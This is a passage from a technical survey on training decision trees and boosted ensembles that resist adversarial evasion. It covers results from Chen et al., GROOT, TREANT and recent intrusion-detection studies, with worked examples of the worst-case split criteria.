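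Calzavara and colleagues built their method on LightGBM, a boosting library similar to XGBoost, and tested it on a census data set of about 48,000 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year. In their scenario, a person who earns less wants the model to predict a high income to qualify for a loan. The attacker can add up to eight working hours a week and \$2,500 of capital gains, and can misstate four categorical features within limits. Calzavara and colleagues also implemented adversarial boosting for comparison. The table shows results against the strongest attacker on about 9,000 test cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

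| Model | Precision, no attack | Precision, attack | Recall | F1, no attack | F1, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.630 |
| Adversarial boosting | 0.842 | 0.822 | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.626 |
| Smooth maximum | 0.764 | 0.653 | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.658 |

Recall is the same with and without an attack because high earners have no reason to alter their data. For each test case, the evaluation tried every representative that the attacker's rules allow. It is therefore as good as an exact verifier for this attacker, and the figures under attack do not depend on how well a search performed.

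The smooth maximum has the best F1 both with and without an attack. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that the altered versions act like additional training data and help the model generalise. They attribute adversarial boosting's low recall to its many extra low-income examples, which led it to predict low income too often.

The ranking changes with the measure, however. About a quarter of the people are high earners, so the precision and recall figures imply an adversarial accuracy of roughly 81% for the ordinary model, 85% for adversarial boosting and 83% for the smooth maximum. The order is the same whatever the exact share of high earners. Adversarial boosting makes the fewest mistakes under attack, but it misses half of the high earners. It might therefore suit a lender who mainly fears false claims of high income better than one who also wants to lend to people who qualify.

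The smooth maximum is practical here because the rules allow the attacker at most $2\times2\times2\times3\times3\times6 = 432$ versions of one person. An image with 784 pixels would have $2^{784}$ versions even with only two reachable intervals per pixel. Calzavara and colleagues leave it to future work to avoid listing every version. The evidence also comes from a single data set.

### Copies from black-box attacks

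In 2026, several papers on phishing and network intrusion tested a simpler method, in which the defender generates altered examples once and retrains the model. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) used Square Attack, which proposes random changes within the perturbation radius and keeps those that raise the model's loss. The attack needs only the model's output scores, so it works on trees. Rajhans and Khawarev added altered copies equal to 25% of the training set, generated at a radius of 0.3 standard deviations per feature, and retrained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of two data sets. One contains 10,000 phishing and legitimate web addresses, and the other, UNSW-NB15, contains 82,332 records of network traffic.

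Their main measure is accuracy under attack, averaged over radii from 0 to 0.3. They tested each model on 300 examples with Square Attack and with ZOO, which estimates gradients from tiny changes to the input, and on 120 examples with HopSkipJump. The undefended XGBoost model for phishing scored 0.980 under ZOO, close to its clean accuracy of 0.981, but only 0.362 under Square Attack. ZOO fails because a tree ensemble has no useful gradients to estimate, so testing with ZOO alone would have made the model seem almost immune.

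Retraining helped this model most. Its average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's accuracy under attack rose from 0.184 to 0.340 and its clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points, while XGBoost's accuracy under attack rose by 0.075. The phishing forest's accuracy under attack fell from 0.769 to 0.720, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Rajhans and Khawarev think the radius used for the copies was too large for a model that already had some resistance, and they recommend tuning it.

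Rajhans and Khawarev ran no exact verifier, so these scores are upper bounds on adversarial accuracy. The low bound for the retrained forest on UNSW-NB15 is informative, since it shows that adversarial accuracy on those examples is at most 0.07 at the full radius. The 0.755 for phishing is harder to interpret, because it comes mainly from the attack used in training, with a limit of 150 queries per input. A longer search might find many more evasions. The other two attacks give limited support for a real gain. On UNSW-NB15, the XGBoost model also improved by 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump, but the forest hardly changed under either. Kantchelian and colleagues solved the exact problem for 1,000 trees of depth 4 in 2016, so an exact check of these 200-tree models might have been feasible.

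The phishing result also relies on unrealistic attacks. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the features as having two or three possible values. A yes/no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the attack can move it by at most 0.15, to a value that no real web page has. Such a shift changes a prediction only if the learner placed a threshold very close to one of the two real values. Some of the improvement may therefore be resistance to inputs that cannot occur. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that their attacks ignore such constraints, including the link between packet and byte counts in network traffic.

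### Copies from attacks on another model

A defender can also generate altered examples by attacking a different model, since attacks often transfer from one model to another. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, ran eight attacks on a neural network trained to detect network intrusions and tested the altered records on fourteen other models, many of them tree ensembles. The data set has 6.3 million traffic records, 82% of them benign. Undefended models often failed on the transferred records. The share of malicious records detected fell from 0.97 on clean data to 0.65 when the test set included altered ones for the random forest, from 0.97 to 0.74 for XGBoost, and from 0.98 to 0.87 for LightGBM.

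Alatawi then retrained the models with about 821,000 altered records, so that each model classified records as normal, attack or adversarial. The attack success rate, the share of altered records that a model classified as normal, fell from an average of 0.56 to 0.25. For an ensemble of LightGBM models, it fell to 0.03. (The abstract gives the starting value as 0.41.) This ensemble let through none of the altered records from seven of the attacks, but 27% of those from ZOO.

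These are good results against the attacks in the study, but they are weak evidence of adversarial accuracy. The altered test records came from the same eight attacks on the same neural network as the altered training records, and nobody attacked the retrained models directly. The separate label also lets a model succeed by recognising traces that a particular attack program leaves. Such traces seem to exist, since a second classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had produced a record. An attacker who uses a different program, or who searches against the defended model, may leave no such traces. The defended ensemble's balanced accuracy of 0.98 comes from a test set that mixes clean and altered records, so it doesn't show how much the defense reduced clean accuracy.

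*Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a generative adversarial network. This is a neural network trained to produce realistic samples, in this case near the boundary between the classes. Every model trained without the added samples failed completely on the generated attacks. After training on such samples, almost all models did at least as well on the attacks as on clean data. A worst-case attacker could never improve a model's performance, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. The test therefore measures how well the models recognise the generator's output, not how well they resist the worst allowed change.

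The same study found that training a single decision tree on the generated samples sharply increased its rate of instability under harmless random noise, to as much as 49.09%. A tree trained this way can thus do well against the attacks it was trained for while becoming less reliable on ordinary variations of its inputs.

### Random noise

Copies with random noise take the least computation to make, since the defender doesn't need to run an attack. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, add Gaussian noise as one part of a larger defense. They train ten classifiers on different subsets of the features and let a random third of them vote on each input. When they tested the defense with each part removed, an attack that searches along selected directions succeeded on 36.80% of inputs without the noise, compared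 with 32.49% with it. The noise reduced clean accuracy from 97.2% to 96.5%. Removing the selection of features raised the attack's success rate much more, to 51.45%.

The attack was not used in training, so this test is more informative than one that reuses the training attack. But the attack is still a search that can fail, and the random vote makes searching harder without necessarily moving the decision boundaries away from the inputs. The whole data set has 600 synthetic points with ten features, so a difference of 4.3 percentage points is at most 26 inputs. The undefended baseline was a support vector machine, and Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues do not report results for trees.

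Random noise would also probably help little in general, because it rarely produces the combination of changes an attack needs. Suppose an attack on a tree ensemble works only if ten features cross their thresholds at once, and noise independently pushes each one across with a probability of 0.3. A noisy copy then reproduces the attack with a probability of $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, whereas an attacker can search for the combination instead of relying on chance. In the intrusion study with generated samples, one scenario replaced the generator with Gaussian noise for infiltration attacks, and the model still failed completely on the generated infiltration attacks.

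## Choosing splits by their worst-case score

In 2019, Chen and colleagues changed how the learner scores splits instead of adding altered copies to the training data. For each candidate split, their learner computes the split's score after an attacker has moved the training points in the worst possible way, and it picks the split with the best worst-case score.

### The max-min criterion

Let $S(j,t,I)$ be the score for splitting the points $I$ at a node on feature $j$ with threshold $t$, where a higher score is better, as with the gain in XGBoost. An ordinary learner looks for the $j$ and $t$ with the highest $S$. Chen and colleagues replace $S$ with a robust score,

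$$RS(j,t,I) = \min_{I'} S(j,t,I'),$$

where $I'$ ranges over every data set the attacker could produce by moving each point anywhere inside its own box $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ and leaving its label alone. The learner takes the split with the highest $RS$. This is a max-min problem, because the learner maximises a quantity that the attacker has already minimised. For a measure such as weighted Gini impurity, where lower is better, the attacker maximises and the learner minimises.

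Since a split tests only one feature, a point can cross the threshold only if its value on feature $j$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $t$. These points form the ambiguity set,

$$\Delta I = \{\, i \in I : |x_{ij} - t| \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

All other points stay on their side whatever the attacker does.

For example, suppose a learner is choosing between two splits at a node with ten benign and ten malicious inputs. Only the malicious inputs move, because nobody has a reason to make a harmless message look like spam. Split A sends eight benign inputs and one malicious input to the left, and the rest to the right. Three of the nine malicious inputs on the right are in its ambiguity set. Split B separates the classes less cleanly, but its ambiguity set is empty.

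| | Split A, no attack | Split A, attack | Split B, with or without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left: benign, malicious | 8, 1 | 8, 4 | 9, 3 |
| Right: benign, malicious | 2, 9 | 2, 6 | 1, 7 |
| Weighted Gini impurity | 0.2525 | 0.4167 | 0.3125 |

Under attack, the left side of split A has twelve points and an impurity of $2\times\tfrac{8}{12}\times\tfrac{4}{12} = 0.444$, and the right side has eight points and an impurity of 0.375, so the weighted average is 0.4167. Ordinary training picks split A because its score without an attack, 0.2525, is below split B's 0.3125. Robust training picks split B because its score under attack is also 0.3125, which is below split A's 0.4167.

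The worst attack was easy to find here because the attacker's best option was to move all three points. In general, the attacker chooses whether each ambiguous point ends up on the left or the right, so $m$ ambiguous points allow $2^m$ assignments. Finding the worst one is a 0-1 integer problem, which Chen and colleagues describe as NP-hard in general. The learner would have to solve it for every threshold on every feature at every node.

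How hard it is to find a split's worst case in practice depends on the score. Gini impurity and information gain depend only on how many points of each class are on each side. If the ambiguity set has ten benign and ten malicious points, there are about a million assignments but only $11 \times 11 = 121$ different pairs of counts. In boosting, each point has its own derivatives $g_i$ and $h_i$, so the score depends on which points move as well as how many. Chen and colleagues therefore use one approximation for single classification trees and another for boosted trees.

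### Balancing the classes

For single trees with two classes, they use information gain, which is the node's entropy minus the weighted average entropy of its children. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, and like the Gini impurity, it is 0 when all points share a class.

Let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the numbers of points of class 0 and class 1 at the node, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ the numbers on the left. Chen and colleagues prove that if

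$$\frac{n_0}{N_0} < \frac{n_1}{N_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n_0+1}{N_0} \le \frac{n_1}{N_1},$$

then moving one class-0 point from right to left lowers the information gain. The same holds with the classes exchanged, and for the Gini impurity. The attacker therefore tries to make the left side hold the same share of each class. If the shares are equal, both children have the same mix of classes as the parent and the split is useless.

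The program tries every possible number $a$ of ambiguous class-0 points on the left. For each $a$ it computes how many ambiguous class-1 points would have to be on the left to equalise the shares,

$$b = \frac{N_1 (n_0^o + a)}{N_0} - n_1^o,$$

where $n_0^o$ and $n_1^o$ count the points that are certain to be on the left. Since $b$ is rarely a whole number, the program tries the whole numbers just below and just above it, limits them to the points available, and keeps the pair $(a, b)$ with the smallest difference between the shares. For split A, $a$ must be 0 and $b = 10 \times 8/10 - 1 = 7$. Only three malicious points can move, so all three go left.

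Any attack the program finds is possible, so the gain it computes is never lower than the true worst case. Moving toward balance lowers the gain, so the remaining error comes mainly from rounding. The larger drawback is time, because the loop runs over the ambiguity set at every threshold. A node with $n$ points and $d$ features can take on the order of $dn^2$ steps, or two billion for 10,000 points and 20 features. Chen and colleagues used this method only on three small data sets.

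### Four cases for boosted trees

For boosting, Chen and colleagues score each split four times and keep the lowest gain:

1. No point moves.
2. All ambiguous points go to the right.
3. All ambiguous points go to the left.
4. The ambiguous points swap sides.

The learner already keeps running sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ as it scans the sorted values of a feature. It needs these sums for only four groups, the safe and ambiguous points on each side, so the extra work per threshold is constant. Chen and colleagues changed only this part of XGBoost, and its other functions still work.

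In the boosting example from earlier, a split leaves four points of class A and one of class B on the left, and the reverse on the right. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the gain is 1. Suppose that one class-A point on the left and one class-B point on the right are ambiguous. If either crosses alone, the gain falls to 0.45. If they swap, the left side has three points of class A and two of class B, $G_L$ changes from $-1.5$ to $-0.5$, and the gain is only 0.11. The robust score is the lowest gain among these four cases, 0.11. They cover every possible attack here because each ambiguous point can end up on either side.

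With more ambiguous points, the worst attack may move only some of them, and the four cases can then miss it. This can also happen when splits are scored by Gini impurity. Suppose that five benign and two malicious points are certain to be on the left, the same numbers are certain to be on the right, and four more malicious points lie on the right but can move. If all four stay, the left has five benign and two malicious points, and the right has five and six. If all four cross, these counts are swapped. Leaving the points, sending them all right, sending them all left and swapping them therefore all give an impurity of 0.4618. But if only two cross, each side has five benign and four malicious points, and the impurity is 0.4938. This equals the impurity of the unsplit node, so the split gives no improvement.

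The error always makes a split look better than it is, because the attacker could carry out any of the four cases. It can also change which split is chosen. This split, at 0.4618, would be chosen over one with no movable points and an impurity of 0.47, although the other split is better under attack. Calzavara and colleagues also criticise the four cases when they present TREANT, a learner that directly minimises the loss under attack.

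### The worst case in closed form

*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) introduced GROOT (Growing Robust Trees), which replaces the loop that balances the classes with a formula that computes the worst-case Gini impurity in constant time.

Let $L_0$ and $L_1$ be the numbers of benign and malicious points that are certain to be on the left, $R_0$ and $R_1$ the same for the right, and $I_1$ the number of malicious points that can move. The attacker chooses how many of the $I_1$ points, $x$, end up on the left. The split is useless when both sides have the same ratio of malicious to benign points:

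$$\frac{L_1 + x}{L_0} = \frac{R_1 + I_1 - x}{R_0}.$$

Solving for $x$ gives

$$x' = \frac{L_0(R_1+I_1) - L_1R_0}{L_0+R_0}.$$

The weighted impurity is concave in $x$, so it rises up to $x'$ and falls after it. The worst choice is therefore 0 if $x'$ is negative and $I_1$ if $x'$ is larger than $I_1$. If $x'$ lies between 0 and $I_1$ but is not a whole number, the learner needs to check only the two whole numbers next to it.

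For split A, $x' = (8 \times 9 - 1 \times 2)/10 = 7$, which the learner clips to 3, giving the impurity of 0.4167 from the table. For the split where the four cases miss the worst case, $x' = (5\times 6 - 2\times 5)/10 = 2$, and the formula gives the true worst case of 0.4938.

If both classes can move, there are two unknowns and usually many worst attacks, because the attacker can keep the sides balanced by moving benign and malicious points together. These attacks lie on a line. Vos and Verwer (2020), in an earlier version with the same title, prove the concavity for this case and choose the attack on the line closest to the points' current positions, since it moves the fewest points. They round both unknowns and clip each to its allowed range.

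Clipping the two numbers separately can miss the worst attack. Suppose a node has 14 points of each class. Four malicious points always fall on the left, and four benign and nine malicious points always fall on the right. The other ten benign points and one malicious point can move, and all eleven are currently on the right. The attacker can make the split useless by moving four benign points to the left, which gives an impurity of 0.5. But the point on the line closest to the current split has two movable benign points and minus two movable malicious points on the left. Clipping raises the minus two to zero, so only two benign points move and the impurity is 0.485. The error is small here, and it can't arise when only one class can move.

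With a constant-time score, sorting each feature's values takes most of the training time, so training time per feature grows as $n\log n$, as it does for an ordinary tree. In the doctoral dissertation *Decision Tree Learning*, Vos (2025) describes the contribution as speeding up one key operation of an existing algorithm.

### More thresholds to try

An ordinary learner needs only one threshold between each pair of neighbouring values, because every threshold in that gap separates the training points in the same way. Under attack, two thresholds in the same gap can have different ambiguity sets, so GROOT tries three for each training point. These are the point's own value and the two ends of the range of thresholds that an attacker can move the point across. For a point at 3.3 and a radius of 0.2, they are 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5.

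The extra thresholds can make a large difference. Suppose ten benign points have the value 0.30, one malicious point has 0.44, ten malicious points have 0.60, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Chen and colleagues place thresholds halfway between neighbouring values, here 0.37 and 0.52. All ten benign points can cross the threshold at 0.37, and the ten malicious points at 0.60 can cross the one at 0.52. GROOT also tries $0.30 + 0.1 = 0.40$, where only the point at 0.44 can cross.

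### Which points the child nodes receive

After choosing a split, GROOT applies the worst-case attack before assigning training points to each child. If the formula puts $x'$ movable points on the left, GROOT moves randomly chosen movable points across the threshold until the left child has that many. For split A, the left child therefore trains on eight benign and four malicious points, and the right child on two benign and six malicious. If another feature can separate the four malicious points from the benign ones, the left child can split on it and catch attackers who cross the first threshold.

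Training still places each movable point in only one child, while a real attacker can choose either. Suppose the left child correctly classifies the three points that crossed. The right child is trained without them, so it may later create a benign leaf in a region that they could also reach. The points count as correctly classified during training, but an attacker can evade the finished tree by leaving them where they were.

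This gap explains why minimising the worst-case Gini impurity minimises only a lower bound on the squared loss under attack, as Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*. Without an attack, ordinary Gini splitting minimises the squared loss itself. A tree can therefore have a good robust score at every node and still have a higher loss under attack than its scores suggest. A defender who needs a guarantee has to verify the finished tree or use a learner that tracks every leaf an input can reach.

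### Describing the attacker

Chen and colleagues mainly use one radius for all features after scaling them to the range from 0 to 1. They note that each feature could have its own radius, which would make the scaling unnecessary. Vos and Verwer go further and let the user describe what the attacker can do to each feature:

- The attacker cannot change the feature.
- The attacker can only increase it, or only decrease it, by any amount.
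- The attacker can change it to any value.
- The attacker can change it by at most $\epsilon$ in either direction.
- The attacker can lower it by at most $\epsilon_l$ and raise it by at most $\epsilon_r$.

All five are cases of the last one. For example, a feature that the attacker can only increase has the limits $(0, \infty)$. A lender could specify that applicants can understate their debts by any amount, overstate their income by up to 10% of its range, and not misstate their age. Ordinary splits on debt would then be of little use, because an applicant with high debts could get below any threshold. The PyPI page for *GROOT* shows the limits as a parameter of a classifier compatible with scikit-learn.

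The user also chooses whether both classes can move or only the malicious one, and this choice affects the result as much as the radius does. In spam filtering, assuming that benign senders could disguise their messages as spam would make the learner reject thresholds that are safe against real spammers.

Each limit applies to one feature at a time, so the user can't specify a total budget for the attacker or require two features to change together. For categorical features, the learner tries every way of dividing the categories into two groups. This avoids the artificial order that comes from coding categories as numbers, but the time grows as $2^c$ for $c$ categories. Ten categories are no problem, while splitting a feature for the fifty US states would take far too long.

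GROOT also has a setting, $\rho$, for the share of movable points whose owners try to evade the model. Most malware authors, for instance, may never adapt their code to a particular detector. The learner keeps a share $1-\rho$ of the movable points in place, both when it scores splits and when it passes points to the child nodes.

In the example, $\rho = 1/3$ means that only one of the three movable points crosses. Split A then has an impurity of 0.32, still slightly worse than split B's 0.3125. In a larger node with the same proportions, the two splits would tie at $\rho \approx 0.29$, and below that the learner would choose split A.

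Changing $\rho$ doesn't affect the training time, so a defender can easily try several values. But the right value is hard to know in advance and may change once the model is in use, because attackers have more reason to adapt when the detector starts to block them. Adversarial accuracy is also measured with the attacker free to alter every input within reach, which favours $\rho = 1$, the value Vos and Verwer used throughout their 2020 experiments.

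### Results for single trees and forests

Chen and colleagues trained single trees with the balancing method on three small data sets. They then computed the exact minimal L∞ distortion needed to cause a misclassification, averaged over up to 100 correctly classified test inputs.

| Data set | Training ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Mean distortion, ordinary | Mean distortion, robust |
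|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.173 | 0.463 |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 0.747 | 0.688 | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| ionosphere | 0.2 | 0.929 | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.358 |

The distortion rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. Clean accuracy went up on two data sets and down on the third. Chen and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the robust score favours thresholds with few points nearby, which also makes the tree less sensitive to noise in the training data, and because the score is more conservative in general, which acts as regularisation. The test sets are too small to settle this. The ionosphere difference comes from four of the 70 test inputs, and the breast-cancer difference comes from one input.

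They also tested random forests on three data sets. The exact mean distortion rose from 0.244 to 0.396 on breast-cancer, from 0.072 to 0.154 on diabetes, and from 0.121 to 0.341 on the images of 2s and 6s. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in each case.

### Results for boosted trees

Evaluating the four cases is fast enough for data sets as large as HIGGS. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary and robust XGBoost models with the same number of trees. For the larger data sets, they attacked 5,000 inputs with a method that only queries the model's predictions, and measured the mean distortion.

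| Data set | Training ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Mean distortion, ordinary | Mean distortion, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.072 | 0.373 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.049 | 0.156 |
| webspam | 0.05 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Sensorless | 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
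| covtype | 0.2 | 0.877 | 0.847 | 0.061 | 0.081 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 0.760 | 0.709 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 0.965 | 0.880 | 0.053 | 0.062 |

On images, robustness improved substantially without reducing accuracy. On the full ten-digit MNIST dataset, the mean distortion rose fivefold, from 0.072 to 0.373. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a threshold in the middle of the range probably leaves few points in the ambiguity set. On tabular data, robustness improved less and accuracy fell more. The robust cod-rna model lost 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, while the attack's mean distortion rose only from 0.053 to 0.062. The exact minimum distortion rose from 0.034 to 0.054. On HIGGS, accuracy fell from 0.760 to 0.709, a large drop for a two-class problem, where guessing gets about half right.

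Part of the accuracy loss comes from stopping training early. On cod-rna, the robust model's accuracy rose from 0.810 with 20 trees to 0.925 with 200, compared with about 0.967 for the ordinary model, while its distortion fell from 0.077 to 0.058. On covtype, clean accuracy similarly rose from 0.775 to 0.894 and distortion fell from 0.125 to 0.073. Adding trees can therefore recover some accuracy, but it reduces robustness.

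The distortions in the table are upper bounds, and they are loose for the ordinary models on HIGGS and webspam. The exact solver ran out of time on both data sets, so the apparent doubling on webspam could partly reflect how well the attack works on each model. The result for 2s and 6s is more reliable because the distortions are exact. Their mean rose from 0.064 for the ordinary model to 0.315 for the robust one, while clean accuracy was 0.998 and 0.997, respectively.

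Unlike adversarial boosting, the robust splits also raised the exact mean distortion on this task, from 0.72 to 1.84 under L1 and from 0.18 to 0.78 under L2. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the early trees, which only the robust splits protect. They also tested shallower ordinary trees on MNIST and found them much less robust than the robust models at every depth they tried.

Training at a given radius doesn't make a model safe at that radius. The robust cod-rna model was trained with $\epsilon = 0.2$, but its exact mean distortion is 0.054, so a much smaller change is enough to flip the prediction for most correctly classified inputs. The mean was also below the training radius on HIGGS, covtype, ijcnn1 and Sensorless. This could be due to the four-case approximation, to each tree guarding only against changes to its own splits, or to a radius so large that no accurate model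 could resist changes of that size. The averages alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. Adversarial accuracy at the training radius would have been more informative, but Chen and colleagues do not report it.

### GROOT's accuracy and speed

Vos and Verwer compared algorithms by adversarial accuracy. They object to mean distortion because it treats all features as equally easy to change by any amount. Their 2021 paper covers 14 tabular data sets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and reports that GROOT trains in seconds to minutes while earlier methods need hours. It reports higher adversarial accuracy only for the tabular data.

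In a two-page conference summary from the same year, Vos and Verwer claim more cautiously that GROOT's trees and forests were as accurate on average as the best existing methods, on 13 tabular data sets with attacks of up to 10% of each feature's range. Single trees trained 1,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than TREANT, and forests trained 100 to 1,000 times faster than the provably robust boosting of Andriushchenko and Hein.

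Vos and Verwer ran the four-case heuristic inside the GROOT code, changing only the score function, and it took about as long as GROOT. The comparison is a fair test of the formula itself because both versions used the same code to try thresholds and pass points to the children. In the 2020 version of the experiments, with trees of depth 4 and a radius of 0.1, adversarial accuracy averaged over 14 data sets was about 0.77 for both GROOT and TREANT, 0.75 for the four-case heuristic and 0.56 for ordinary trees. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking the attacker into account at all, and using the exact worst case added about two percentage points.

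The results behind these averages differ widely between data sets. On breast-cancer, all three robust methods reached an adversarial accuracy of 0.926, and the ordinary tree reached 0.341. On spambase, a set of e-mails, GROOT reached 0.874, the four-case method 0.843 and the ordinary tree 0.340. On haberman and blood-transfusion, the ordinary tree did exactly as well as GROOT. Vos and Verwer attribute this to features whose values lie far apart, although trees that nearly always predict the more common class would give the same pattern. On sonar, GROOT raised adversarial accuracy from 0.049 to 0.432, which is still worse than always predicting the more common of the two classes, since that gets at least half of the inputs right.

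Guo and colleagues reran the methods in 2022 on 18 data sets, with radii chosen for each data set and many more image tasks. GROOT still beat the heuristic of Chen and colleagues, with an average adversarial accuracy of 0.723 against 0.653. Ordinary trees averaged 0.292.

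## Growing a tree to minimise the loss under attack

GROOT and the method of Chen and colleagues assign each point that an attacker could move across a split to one child, but the attacker faces the finished tree and can send the point to either side. A point that increased the loss most on the right when the learner chose the split may increase it more on the left after further splits on the right, and neither method checks for this.

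Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, proposed a greedy learner that does check. A journal version, *Treant* by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, followed in 2020 with a fourth data set and some different results. The learner minimises the loss under attack directly,

$$\mathcal{L}^A(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{z \in A(x_i)} \ell(t(z), y_i),$$

where $t$ is the tree, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $A(x_i)$ is the perturbation set of $x_i$. This is the min-max objective from the introduction, applied to a single tree.

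### An attacker with rules and a budget

Calzavara and colleagues describe the attacker by a list of rewriting rules and a budget $K$. Each rule has the form

$$[a,b] \xrightarrow{\ f\ }_{k} [\delta_l, \delta_u].$$

Under each rule, if feature $f$ has a value between $a$ and $b$, the attacker may add any amount between $\delta_l$ and $\delta_u$ to it, which uses $k$ of the attacker's budget. The attacker can combine and repeat the rules in any order until the budget runs out.

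The order of the attacker's steps can matter. Suppose a feature has the value 9 and the tree tests whether it is at most 12. The attacker has a budget of 2 and can use a rule that costs 1 each time and adds up to 3 to a value between 6 and 10. Adding 3 first gives 12, which still passes the test and is too high for the rule to apply again. Adding 1 first gives 10, and then adding 3 gives 13, which fails the test. An exact evaluation has to consider such sequences, so Calzavara and colleagues list every combination of steps that could lead to a different result.

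Rules can express changes that use different amounts of the attacker's budget, go in only one direction or apply only to some inputs. They can also reproduce an L0 attacker (any change to any feature uses one unit of budget) and approximate an L1 attacker with many small steps. They cannot reproduce the L∞ box, because that would require a separate budget for each feature, which Calzavara and colleagues chose not to implement.

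### Choosing both leaf values at once

For a candidate split, the learner divides the node's training points into three groups. $D_l$ holds the points that go left whatever the attacker does, $D_r$ holds those that always go right, and $D_u$ holds the unknown points, which the attacker can send either way. $D_u$ is the ambiguity set, defined with rules instead of a radius. If the two new leaves predict $y_l$ and $y_r$, the loss under attack is

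$$\sum_{D_l} \ell(y_l, y) + \sum_{D_r} \ell(y_r, y) + \sum_{D_u} \max\{\ell(y_l, y),\ \ell(y_r, y)\}.$$

The side on which an unknown point does more damage depends on the leaf values, and the best leaf values depend on where the unknown points go. Chen and colleagues' heuristic fixes four possible attacks and computes the leaf values for each. TREANT instead keeps the maximum in the formula and searches for the two leaf values directly. With a convex loss, such as squared or logistic loss, the formula is convex in $y_l$ and $y_r$, so a standard numerical solver can find the minimum without listing the $2^m$ ways to place $m$ unknown points.

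Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with squared loss and seven training points labeled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can shift feature $p$ by up to 1 but cannot change feature $q$. The split $p \le 1$ sends the first three points left and the other four right, and the attacker can move only the point labeled 0 across it.

An ordinary learner sets each leaf to the mean of its labels, −1 on the left and 2 on the right, for a total loss of 2. If the attacker moves the point labeled 0 to the right, that point's loss rises from 1 to 4, and the total rises to 5. TREANT sets the leaves to −1.5 and 1.6 instead. This increases the loss without an attack to 3.39, but the attacker can then raise it only to 3.7 by moving the point.

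### Keeping the attacker's best move the best

After the split, each unknown point goes to the child where its loss is larger, so the point labeled 0 joins the four 2s on the right. The learner could then split that child on $q \le 3$, which separates the 0 and one of the 2s from the other three and gives leaves with means 1 and 2. If the attacker still moved the point to the right, the loss under attack would fall from 3.7 to 2.5. But moving it there now causes a loss of only 1 on that point, because the new leaf predicts 1, while leaving it on the left causes a loss of 2.25. The attacker therefore leaves it on the left, and the loss under attack rises slightly, from 3.7 to 3.75.

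TREANT prevents this with a property that Calzavara and colleagues call attack invariance. Whenever the learner splits a leaf, at least one of the two new leaves must still be among the attacker's best options for each point assigned to the old leaf. The learner enforces this with constraints on later leaf values. Let $\gamma$ be the loss an unknown point would have had in the child the attacker rejected. From then on, the point's loss must be at least $\gamma$ in the subtree the attacker chose and at most $\gamma$ in the subtree the attacker rejected.

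In the example, $\gamma$ is 2.25, so the leaf that holds the 0 must predict at least 1.5. The learner picks 1.5 instead of 1. The attacker is now indifferent between the two sides, and the loss under attack is 3.

| Tree | Leaf values | Loss, no attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split on $p$ | −1; 2 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Robust split on $p$ | −1.5; 1.6 | 3.39 | 3.70 |
| Second split, no constraint | −1.5; 1, 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
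| Second split, with constraint | −1.5; 1.5, 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The learner passes each constraint down to every child that the attacked point can reach. If the point can reach both children of a later split, both must keep its loss above $\gamma$. This is somewhat stricter than necessary, because one child would be enough to preserve the attack.

### What the guarantee covers

Because of attack invariance, the loss that the learner computes at a node is the true loss under attack on the training points. TREANT accepts a split only if it lowers this loss, so each accepted split improves the tree against the assumed attacker on the training data. This improvement is not guaranteed for new inputs or for an attacker with other abilities.

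It also doesn't make the tree optimal. In the example, TREANT never revisits the left leaf after setting it to −1.5. With the same splits, leaf values of −1.25, 1.25 and 2 would give a loss under attack of 2.75 instead of 3. Finding the best splits and leaf values together requires exact optimisation.

TREANT's implementation doesn't let a path test an attackable feature twice, so a single tree can't isolate a middle range of that feature, such as incomes between two thresholds. The restriction is needed because the learner records how much of the budget the attacker has used to get each point to the current node, but not how far the attacker moved each feature.

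Calzavara and colleagues mainly use TREANT to train the trees of a random forest, where the guarantee is weaker. If the forest averages its trees' outputs and the loss is convex, the loss of the average output is never higher than the average of the trees' losses. The forest's loss under attack is therefore at most the average of the trees' separate losses under attack. But TREANT does not minimise the forest's own loss, and it controls each tree's loss only on the random sample used to train that tree.

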